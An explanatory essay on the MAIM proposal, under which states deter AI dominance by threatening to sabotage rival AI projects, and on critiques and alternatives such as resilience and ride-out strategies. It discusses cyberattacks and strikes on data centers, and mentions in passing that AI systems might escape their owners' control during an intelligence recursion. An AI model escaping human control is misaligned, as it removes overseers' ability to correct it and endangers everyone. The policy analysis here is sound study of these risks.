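# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: objections about credibility, escalation and the entrapment of allies

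## What the proposal says and the ideas needed to judge it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which a country would refrain from trying to dominate others through artificial intelligence because it would expect them to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper released that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower launched a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in reply.

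The paper's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. A companion article for general readers, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, outlines the last two. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips and tracking them about as closely as governments track uranium. Competitiveness means securing a country's own supply of chips and military technology, which for the United States involves relying less on factories in Taiwan. Neither part has caused much of the dispute. Even Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, endorse both aims while doubting that the deterrence scheme would hold.

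### What a state would be trying to stop

The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear is that only one state will have it. That state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not effectively resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons as possible results of such a lead, but they put more weight on how quickly the leading state could keep inventing and fielding new weapons.

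They think the most likely route there is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design their successors. The 2025 paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. If their output simply added up, the copies would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. The real gain would surely be smaller, because experiments take time and chips, and copies of one mind will often have the same idea. But the argument does not depend on the full million. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American lead over China of roughly that length from 2022 to 2025.

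Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI systems, gives saboteurs a target. Frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the buildings housing it are too large and too hot to move underground easily.

Wildeford and Delaney set out the argument that follows from these premises, with the United States ahead and China behind. China would rather risk war than live under American domination. The United States, knowing this, would rather give up some AI development than fight China. So both hold back, and the balance of power survives. The TIME article also describes the reverse case, in which Beijing is on the cusp of superintelligence and Washington might well threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. A further motive applies whoever is ahead. A state that starts a recursion might lose control of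 the result, which would endanger everyone, including its own allies.

Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the proposal is a forecast or a recommendation. A reader defending the paper in the comments beneath their essay replied that it is both. The forecast is that states can spy on and cripple rival projects and will have reason to do so. The recommendation is that states should keep their own projects open to such interference even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect. In questions and answers attached to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks.

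### The escalation ladder

In the paper, a maiming attack is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. Such attacks are part of an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe, starting with spying.

1. Espionage. A state watches rival laboratories to learn what they are building and how close they are. This breaks nothing, though it shades into sabotage sooner than one might think: the same defender of the paper counts stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, as arguably a maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap between the two sides.
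2. Covert sabotage. The state secretly interferes with the project so that work fails or equipment breaks. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Secrecy lowers the risk of a reprisal, but a victim who blames the failure on bad luck has received no warning.
3. Overt cyberattack. The state disrupts the project through computer networks and makes no effort to pass the damage off as an accident. The attack now carries a message as well as a cost.
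4. Physical strikes. The targets are data centers or the power plants that feed them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise reads the proposal as covering energy infrastructure along with compute.
5. Wider hostilities. The state attacks, or threatens, things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for an attacker to escalate gradually instead of starting with whatever works. Gradual escalation leaves the other side room to back down, and the attacker may not know whether milder methods will succeed until it has tried them.

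The fourth rung has had a rough precedent since March 2026. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) adds that the company expected a prolonged recovery. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first air strikes in any conflict to target data centers deliberately. Iran's Fars News Agency linked the Bahrain attack to the centers' support for enemy military and intelligence work, which Amazon would not comment on. A state has shown that it can and will hit commercial data centers during a conflict. But the strikes were not meant to halt a superintelligence project, and they are weak evidence on whether a government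 would start hostilities this way in peacetime.

States may also respond to the threat by hardening their AI facilities, that is, making them harder to find, enter, disrupt or destroy. This could make the milder steps on the escalation ladder ineffective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence and cooperation over an AI race, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the missile threat would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

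### Denial and punishment, preemption and prevention

All deterrence needs a red line, which is the action by a rival that is meant to trigger a response, and a threat that the rival believes. MIRI divides this belief into capability and will. The rival must think that the threatening state can carry out the threat and would do so despite the harm to itself. The threatened harm must also outweigh whatever the rival hopes to gain.

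That cost can take two forms. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains. Most of the ladder is denial, since a state that loses its training run or data center has failed to get what it wanted. MIRI observes that the top rung, attacks on non-AI assets, crosses over into punishment. Strategists often regard denial, where it is credible, as steadier and less escalatory than punishment. If sabotage cannot reliably make a project fail, the proposal has to rely on its most dangerous rung.

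Preemptive and preventive attacks differ in timing. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that the state thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, treats both as anticipatory attacks and reduces the decision to two variables: how certain the enemy's attack is if nobody forestalls it, and how much better off the state would be if it struck first.

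Writers on MAIM don't use "preventive" and "preemptive" consistently. The phrase is "preventive sabotage" in the abstract of the 2025 paper and "preemptive sabotage" in the TIME article, while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption. By the ordinary definitions, disabling an unfinished AI project looks preventive, much closer to the Osirak strike than to the 1967 war. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably disagree, because they expect states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and they argue that pursuing it can count as an act of war.

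The traditional legal standard that *Striking First* describes permits anticipatory self-defense only against an attack that is imminent and nearly certain, which rules out prevention. Some legal scholars had proposed an exception for a state about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, with Osirak as the model. That exception would fit a strike on an AI project on the verge of recursion rather well, but it had not won wide acceptance when RAND published the study.

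### How the proposal differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation. Each side keeps enough weapons safe to destroy the other even after being attacked, and because both know this, neither attacks first. Under MAIM, a state would instead disrupt a rival's AI project before it is finished, because a state that waited to be attacked might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this contrast and compare their scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

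The penalty under MAIM differs from the nuclear one in size as well as in timing. A nuclear aggressor stands to lose its cities, while a state that defies the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder stands to lose its AI project, which is roughly what it would give up by complying. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection early on, and it explains why so much of the later argument depends on how thoroughly sabotage would work.

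Wildeford and Delaney make the most systematic comparison. They name seven features that keep nuclear deterrence stable and look for each in the AI case. Four they judge to be missing:

- an unmistakable red line, because AI progress is gradual and has no equivalent of a missile launch
- visibility, because a rival may conceal a project or outsiders may misjudge how capable it is
- attribution, because AI could help an attacker imitate someone else
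- a shared understanding of the rules, which states do not yet have

They mark the other three as uncertain. A state may not keep its ability to strike back, a strike on an AI project may not succeed, and AI systems, unlike warheads, might escape their owners' control.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM as a retaliatory system, which it isn't. They have a point about attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could never identify the saboteur. Their reply is weaker on visibility and the chance of success. A state that relies on disruption has to find the right project in time and stop it, and on the proposal's own premises it may not get a second chance. Retaliation also still matters, because the saboteur has to fear it.

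Mutual assured destruction and MAIM both depend on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. Under MAIM, AI developers would similarly have to stay exposed to sabotage, and the range of workable security levels may be narrow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a closely related "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to see one another's progress and interfere with it.

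Nuclear deterrence has lasted for generations, but Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Allies, and where the disagreements lie

MIRI's analysis and the one by Wildeford and Delaney both treat the proposal as a contest between the United States and China. But both countries have partners, and American alliances in particular involve many states that would have little say over a decision to sabotage.

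Scholars of alliances distinguish two risks, entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment means being dragged into a conflict over an ally's interests that one does not share, or shares only slightly. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) gives the example of Japan in the late 1950s, which feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union or China. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give expected support, or its departure from the alliance. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 when it let Germany take the Sudetenland despite a treaty of mutual assistance. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, and *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) made this tension central to the theory of alliances.

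Opinion on MAIM falls into three broad positions. Hendrycks and his co-authors hold that open threats of sabotage, joined to communication and inspection, are more stable than an unmanaged race. Others would rely on resilience and restraint in place of such threats. MIRI's researchers want states to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of compute, and Barnett and Scher would have many countries agree on a halt. The disputes between them come down to five questions:

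- Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?
- Could a state know when to act, and would its rivals believe that it would?
- Does the threat encourage attacking first?
- How could allies be drawn into the conflict?
- How could a coalition divide the risks of acting?

There is plenty of published argument about MAIM on the first three but little on allies and coalitions, where most of the reasoning has to be inferred from alliance theory and older crises.

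## The case for threatening sabotage

Defenders of MAIM predict that governments will try to stop a rival they see approaching superintelligence, whatever strategists advise. They conclude that states should make their threats orderly enough to keep the sabotage from turning into a war.

### Why rivals would interfere

In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described how superintelligence might take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could detect missile submarines underwater, locate mobile launchers on land, or produce a missile defense that works. Any of these might prove impossible. But a government that stayed calm about a rival's superintelligence would be assuming that no such breakthrough was possible, and Hendrycks doubts that governments would take that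 risk.

The risk of losing control of an AI would alarm even a government that trusted the builder's intentions. Hendrycks pointed out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think such a loss of control could happen.

Promises of restraint would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The IAPS review explains that even a sincere promise would be weak, because countries keep inconvenient promises partly to avoid punishment, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could not be punished. As a possible solution, the review suggests that the United States write into its models' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule.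 But the United States might not want to constrain itself so tightly, and China would need a way to check that the rule was there.

A better objection in the same review is that an American government able to crush China might well decide to leave it alone. If a few Chinese warheads survived, American cities would still be at risk, and a confrontation would use up resources that the United States could put into its own growth. But China's survival would then depend on whether the American government thought an attack was worthwhile, and Beijing would probably risk a good deal to avoid that position.

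Rivals also have the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that one undisclosed flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would let China read nearly everything that happened at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He added that a sizable share of the top researchers there are Chinese nationals with family at home, whom Beijing could pressure, though he stressed that he was not calling them spies. He thought that protecting a laboratory against a superpower would take many years, and that dismissing foreign staff or requiring security clearances would make the laboratory less competitive. A government could not keep a project secret either, because satellites would spot an enormous data center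 in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

That was the position in 2025, and whether large projects will stay so exposed is one of the main points in dispute.

The last step in the argument is that governments with the motive and means for sabotage would act. Wildeford and Delaney, among others, doubted that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This is a good answer for espionage and preparation, but it is less convincing for an open attack on a data center, which a head of government would presumably have to approve knowing that the other side might retaliate.

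### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney had reason to be unsure whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, since the 2025 paper defends both, according to the IAPS review. Zvi Mowshowitz separates the two in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on his AI blog. The descriptive claim is that some crude form of mutual sabotage will arise by default, and the normative claim is that states should deliberately build a better form. The TIME article also makes both kinds of claim, predicting that MAIM will become "the default regime" and then urging the United States to make clear that destabilizing AI projects will provoke retaliation.

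The forecast has some independent support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans across most tasks. The first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would enjoy the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotage whatever the other chooses, so both sabotage. Mutual sabotage can therefore arise without anyone recommending it, but only if the real payoffs match the model's. A game played once also doesn't fit two countries that expect to deal with each other for decades, and the paper's later models add repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring.

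Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst who opposes threats of sabotage, grants in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, which gives the case a little more support. Zvi Mowshowitz puts more weight on the occasions when nobody acted. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly guessing that no country would escalate far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much less ambiguous than an AI system that may be nearing superintelligence.

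In the IAPS review, Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, puts numbers on the forecast. He takes the case in which the United States leads, and asks three questions:

- Would China expect superintelligence in American hands alone to disempower it almost totally? He puts this at about 70%.
- If so, would China sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months? About 60%.
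- If that happened too, would the United States back down instead of risking a world war? About 60%.

Multiplying the three estimates gives roughly 25%. They are one analyst's judgments, and commenters disagreed with them in both directions. One put the chance of a low-level version, mostly cyberattacks, at about 60%, but thought direct strikes much less likely. Another thought that China's leaders would find the idea too outlandish to risk a war over, and that confident Chinese technology executives would keep telling them the country was only slightly behind. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "MAIM" covers both missile strikes and a steady campaign of hacking, which is much easier to believe in.

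Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might end up, and that he did not think China was yet talking in these terms. Since then the idea has at least reached Washington's think tanks. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, published a report called *Superpowers and AGI*. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as a call for the United States to start preparing for military strikes on Chinese data centers. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. His report is not government policy, but it is what the forecast would lead us to expect at an early stage, when analysts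 begin to treat a rival's AI project as a possible target.

The recommendation does not follow from the forecast, because someone could expect sabotage and still want to discourage it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Which of these risks is worth running depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with the Chinese government. People who agree about every fact could still disagree about which risk to run.

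The recommendation depends on the forecast, however. If states would sabotage one another anyway, organizing the practice may reduce the harm, but if they mostly would not, a government that adopted MAIM would be introducing a new threat.

### Making the threats safer

Hendrycks and colleagues pair the threat with measures to control it. A state could adopt some of these on its own, while others need a rival's consent.

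Hendrycks and Khoja would start by clarifying the escalation ladder. If both sides know that a cyberattack on a training run is a warning about that run, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. They also argue that a state should tie its threats to particularly risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. They deny that this requires announcing precise red lines in advance.

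The location of a data center affects the risk of retaliation. In the podcast, Hendrycks borrowed the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which nuclear planners shifted their aim from cities to military bases. An attacker can stop a data center by disabling the power plant beside it. If the same plant supplies a city, hospitals and homes lose power too, and the victim's government comes under much more pressure to retaliate. Attacking a remote data center with its own power supply would do less harm to civilians. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that some states and armed groups have done the reverse, hiding their projects, hardening them or putting them among civilians. A government that expects an attack may find it more useful to shield its data centers with civilians than to build them in remote places.

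Hendrycks wants the United States to develop ways of disabling foreign data centers and their power supplies through computer networks, and to spy more on foreign projects. He thinks that physical strikes would then be "pretty needless." Governments would probably find this the easiest measure to adopt, since they would be doing more of what they already do. But Zvi Mowshowitz singles it out as not obviously beneficial. A state that discovers a rival's preparations inside its power grid can't easily tell whether they target one data center or the whole country.

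States would also refrain from hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. According to the IAPS review, this means supporters of MAIM should not want developers to aim for the highest grade of cybersecurity, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments, so that spying and cyberattacks would still work. This is a strange thing to ask of a government, and how hardening affects the timing of attacks is also disputed.

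Inspections would make states less dependent on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspection of data centers and technology to verify where chips are. Hendrycks's model is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, which makes it a less encouraging precedent. The paper's most cooperative idea is for states to hold off-switches jointly, so that they could halt a project without attacking it.

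In its minimal form, MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. He thinks that much later they might allow a superintelligence project to proceed under multilateral control, or with a clear agreement to share its benefits.

None of these measures would stop a rival determined to race at any cost, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they would still be worth having. Even if nobody attacked, the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. If it also ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more serious. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to behave this way once it foresees how others would respond.

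### Who is the aggressor?

By September 2025 several critics had argued that MAIM would be unstable. Rehman and colleagues warned that a state working from poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to watch one another's progress and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard.

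Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but deny that they count against the proposal, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This reply answers critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world in which superintelligence causes no alarm, but not those who think MAIM increases the dangers or who have another solution in mind.

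Rehman and colleagues had also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival threatening to sabotage the project is defending itself. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, let alone an act of war, but they expect norms to change as security experts understand the stakes. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

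The self-defense argument is hard to dismiss if a project really would leave every other country at its owner's mercy, because resistance would be useless by the time of the first hostile act. But such a project is difficult to identify. A company may be building the same system to sell software or develop medicines, with no thought of dominating anyone, and its government may not know how far along it is. And if the United States and China each see the other's leading laboratory as a bid for dominance, each can claim self-defense for attacking it, and the principle gives neither a reason to stop.

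Hendrycks and Khoja's most hopeful claim is that threats of sabotage would lead to cooperation. Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their data centers for the sake of good relations, but a government that expects sabotage has a better reason to, because an inspection might persuade its rival that the data center is harmless. The threat would also help to enforce an agreement afterward. Wary states would probably reject a voluntary halt on AI development unless they could detect cheating and stop it, and the ability to sabotage a cheater's project would give them a way to stop it.

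This is plausible, and arms control between the superpowers grew out of mutual fear. But fear of sabotage also gives a government a reason to keep inspectors out, because an inspector who can confirm what a data center is doing also learns where to attack it.

### The comparison with unstructured preemption

The defense of MAIM depends on what one compares it with. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with "unstructured preemption," in which states attack one another's AI projects when they become frightened enough, with no agreed escalation ladder, no inspections and little idea of what the other side will tolerate. The stabilizing measures look like an improvement on that, because fewer attacks would result from misunderstandings and those that happened would do less damage.

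The comparison holds only if publicizing and organizing the threats does not make attacks so much more likely that it cancels the gain. If clearer rules halved the harm done by the average attack but doubled the number of attacks, the total harm would be the same.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions under which AGI might tempt states into war. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a RAND paper on the same subject, which finds preventive attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to get there to keep its lead. MAIM requires nearly the same beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* says that the main decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." The IAPS review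 accordingly lists making China more worried about a race to superintelligence as something a supporter of MAIM might want to do. According to Import AI, telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could prepare them for it, but it could also give them a reason to attack.

Defenders can answer that leaders will come to these beliefs anyway as AI improves, and that it is better for them to do so with rules in place than during a crisis. They could add that a threat can't deter anyone if it is kept secret.

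The reception of Stokes's report is one small example of what public discussion can lead to. According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, the American arms analyst William Hartung called strikes on Chinese data centers extremely reckless and warned that they could start a war between two nuclear powers. The article also complained that merely discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. An angry article is far less serious than an attack, and it doesn't show how officials in Beijing reacted or what they would have assumed about American plans if Stokes had kept quiet. *Against racing to AGI* reaches no conclusion on whether a deterrence regime or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

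## The case for resilience and restraint instead

Some of MAIM's critics think a country should protect its own AI projects, leave its rival's alone and prepare society for the harm that AI may do. Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), first took this position in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the MAIM proposal published the same month.

As Mazarr later summarized their commentary, they thought the threat was not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the threat would slow anyone down, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack, and so had a reason to hurry. They thought spies would struggle to tell when the dangerous moment had arrived,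 and that the two sides could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

A saboteur can stop one intelligence recursion without destroying a whole national industry, so the objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than it sounds. Mazarr and Karl Mueller, both at RAND, have each since worked out an alternative to MAIM, Mueller with their colleague David Frelinger. Much of the case for resilience therefore comes from a few researchers at one institution, although some of its premises have outside support.

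### Why gradual progress would leave nothing to preempt

The argument in Mazarr's 2026 essay depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps," probably over a longer period than some AI forecasters suggest. He also expects superintelligence to be jagged, far ahead of people in some fields and much less useful in others. He argues that extra intelligence won't bring proportionate gains in biology or strategic decision-making, because both involve too many interacting causes and too much chance. Even when AI makes a discovery, scientists have to validate it and factories have to build the resulting products, which can take years. He thinks researchers will also need new kinds of models and more varied arrangements of chips, which would make progress even more uneven.

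If he is right, there will never be a moment when one country becomes able to dominate the other and the other must attack or submit. A government that falls behind in drone control, for example, has a serious problem, but it has time to work on it.

Mazarr instead expects smaller and more numerous dangers. Someone might use AI to invent a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model might cause harm that nobody intended. When he wrote, he thought the first such incidents could be only months away. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and bombing that power's data centers would not prevent the rest.

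James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, supports part of this with a different argument. His chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, addresses the fear that AI could strip a country of its nuclear deterrent. A defender can add decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. The attacker cannot test a disarming strike under real conditions, so it could never be very confident of success. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into the country or sending it toward a port in an undersea drone.

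Fearon concludes that a country with an enormous lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, provided the rival had arranged its forces well. The case for restraint therefore depends less on Mazarr's forecast, because China could still destroy American cities even if AI research sped up dramatically.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter, but he does not think either government currently expects a decisive moment. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In the same collection,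 Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to make better use of the technology. China would then have little reason to wreck the laboratories it was learning from.

### Resilient Equilibrium

The first element of Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is restraint. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would make its pledge official doctrine. They would also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and each would avoid using its new capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate the other. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

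Promises not to attack data centers may be worth more than promises not to misuse superintelligence, because a country that breaks the first kind does so while its victim can still retaliate. Their weakness is covert sabotage, which a government could carry out without anyone being able to prove it.

The second element is better intelligence about foreign AI programs, about which capabilities are advancing fastest, and about who caused an attack or accident. Mazarr expects such intelligence to eventually matter more than intelligence on rival armed forces.

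The third element is continued investment in AI, including the skills and institutions a society needs to use it. A country that keeps up with its rival is less likely to do something desperate. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. But this investment is hard to reconcile with restraint. If each side invests enough to be sure of not falling behind, and neither trusts its estimate of the other, the result could look very much like a race. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would lead developers to neglect safety until humans lost control of AI altogether, and no power grid or hospital system could be made resilient to that. They want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race, particularly since China does not yet seem intent on one.

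Resilience is the fourth element and, for Mazarr, the most important. Part of it protects the AI industry from attack. The United States would disperse, conceal, harden and defend its facilities, and build in spare capacity. The larger part protects everyone else and includes much stronger cybersecurity, training for the public, plans for running essential services when some systems are down, and work on keeping AI under human control.

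The intelligence and resilience elements are also in tension. Mazarr wants each country to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but he also wants the United States to hide parts of its own. If both countries hid their facilities well, neither would get the reassurance that better intelligence is meant to provide. More generally, Mueller writes that a state cannot maximize both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

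### Does MAIM turn Cold War logic upside down?

Mazarr's sharpest criticism is that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither superpower could win by striking first. Both experimented with first-strike weapons and plans, but he thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Under MAIM, striking first would become the normal way to enforce the rules.

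He wants resilience to deter attacks, as nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike did in the Cold War. An attacker would know that its victim could withstand an attack and retaliate in various ways, so it could not expect to go unpunished.

Hendrycks and Khoja have already answered that they never meant MAIM to work by retaliation. Mazarr's analogy between hardened missile silos and hardened data centers also has a problem. Hardened silos reassured both sides by protecting each country's ability to hit back. If MAIM's defenders are right, the research in a hardened data center might take away the rival's ability to hit back, so protecting it could frighten the rival. The analogy holds only if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive a superintelligent opponent, and if leaders on both sides believe it.

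### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a force that rides out an attack survives it and can still respond. The strategy would give the American AI industry some of that resilience, so that an attack would achieve little and research would continue.

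Defenders would have a lot to protect. Mueller's earlier chapter lists laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could fire missiles at a data center, hack a model, or bribe or assassinate a researcher, and each threat calls for a different defense. Leaving some of these targets exposed could waste much of the effort of defending the others, since the attacker would choose the weak point.

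The other half of the strategy is to counter new weapons that AI gives to an adversary. If China used AI to get better at finding American submarines, for example, the United States might use better decoys or operate its submarines differently. It would not need to attack the data center where the Chinese system was trained. Judging what a specific weapon can do is also easier than judging how close a laboratory is to superintelligence.

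Frelinger and Mueller's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward. They say their strategy is not a plan for winning the race to AGI or for slowing it down. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The preparations would be useful whether AGI came soon or late, and whoever built it first, so the United States would not have to bet on winning or wait for China to agree to a limit.

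The risk of betting on winning the AI race is easy to underestimate. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog assessment of the strategy, lists five assumptions that the authors find in the case for racing: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack, the advantage lasts, and the disruption at home stays manageable. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

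The same assessment questions whether the strategy is "relatively low-cost," given the price of spare facilities, new agencies and defenses against weapons that do not exist yet. Mueller's chapter had already conceded much of this. A government pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and the more valuable it thinks AGI will be, the more it will resent measures that slow its developers. Private companies own most of the American facilities and may refuse to sacrifice efficiency for a threat they do not believe in.

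Jackson (2026) gives a partial answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He treats AI competition as a marathon as well as a sprint, in which countries try to accumulate the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that spends more on resilience and loses some speed could still come out ahead. But this argument will not persuade a government that thinks the first country to reach superintelligence can end the competition.

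Protection also deters some attacks better than others. Mueller notes that an attacker with almost nothing to lose by trying has little reason to hold back, even when success is very unlikely. A missile strike on a well-defended data center might look both pointless and dangerous, but a hacker who fails can try again. Resilience would probably limit the damage from attacks on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder without stopping the attempts.

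### Hardening, secrecy and massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a much tougher alternative. The United States could harden its AI projects, make it hard for rivals to tell how advanced the projects were or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this "a risky strategy" and do not recommend it, but they claim it is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

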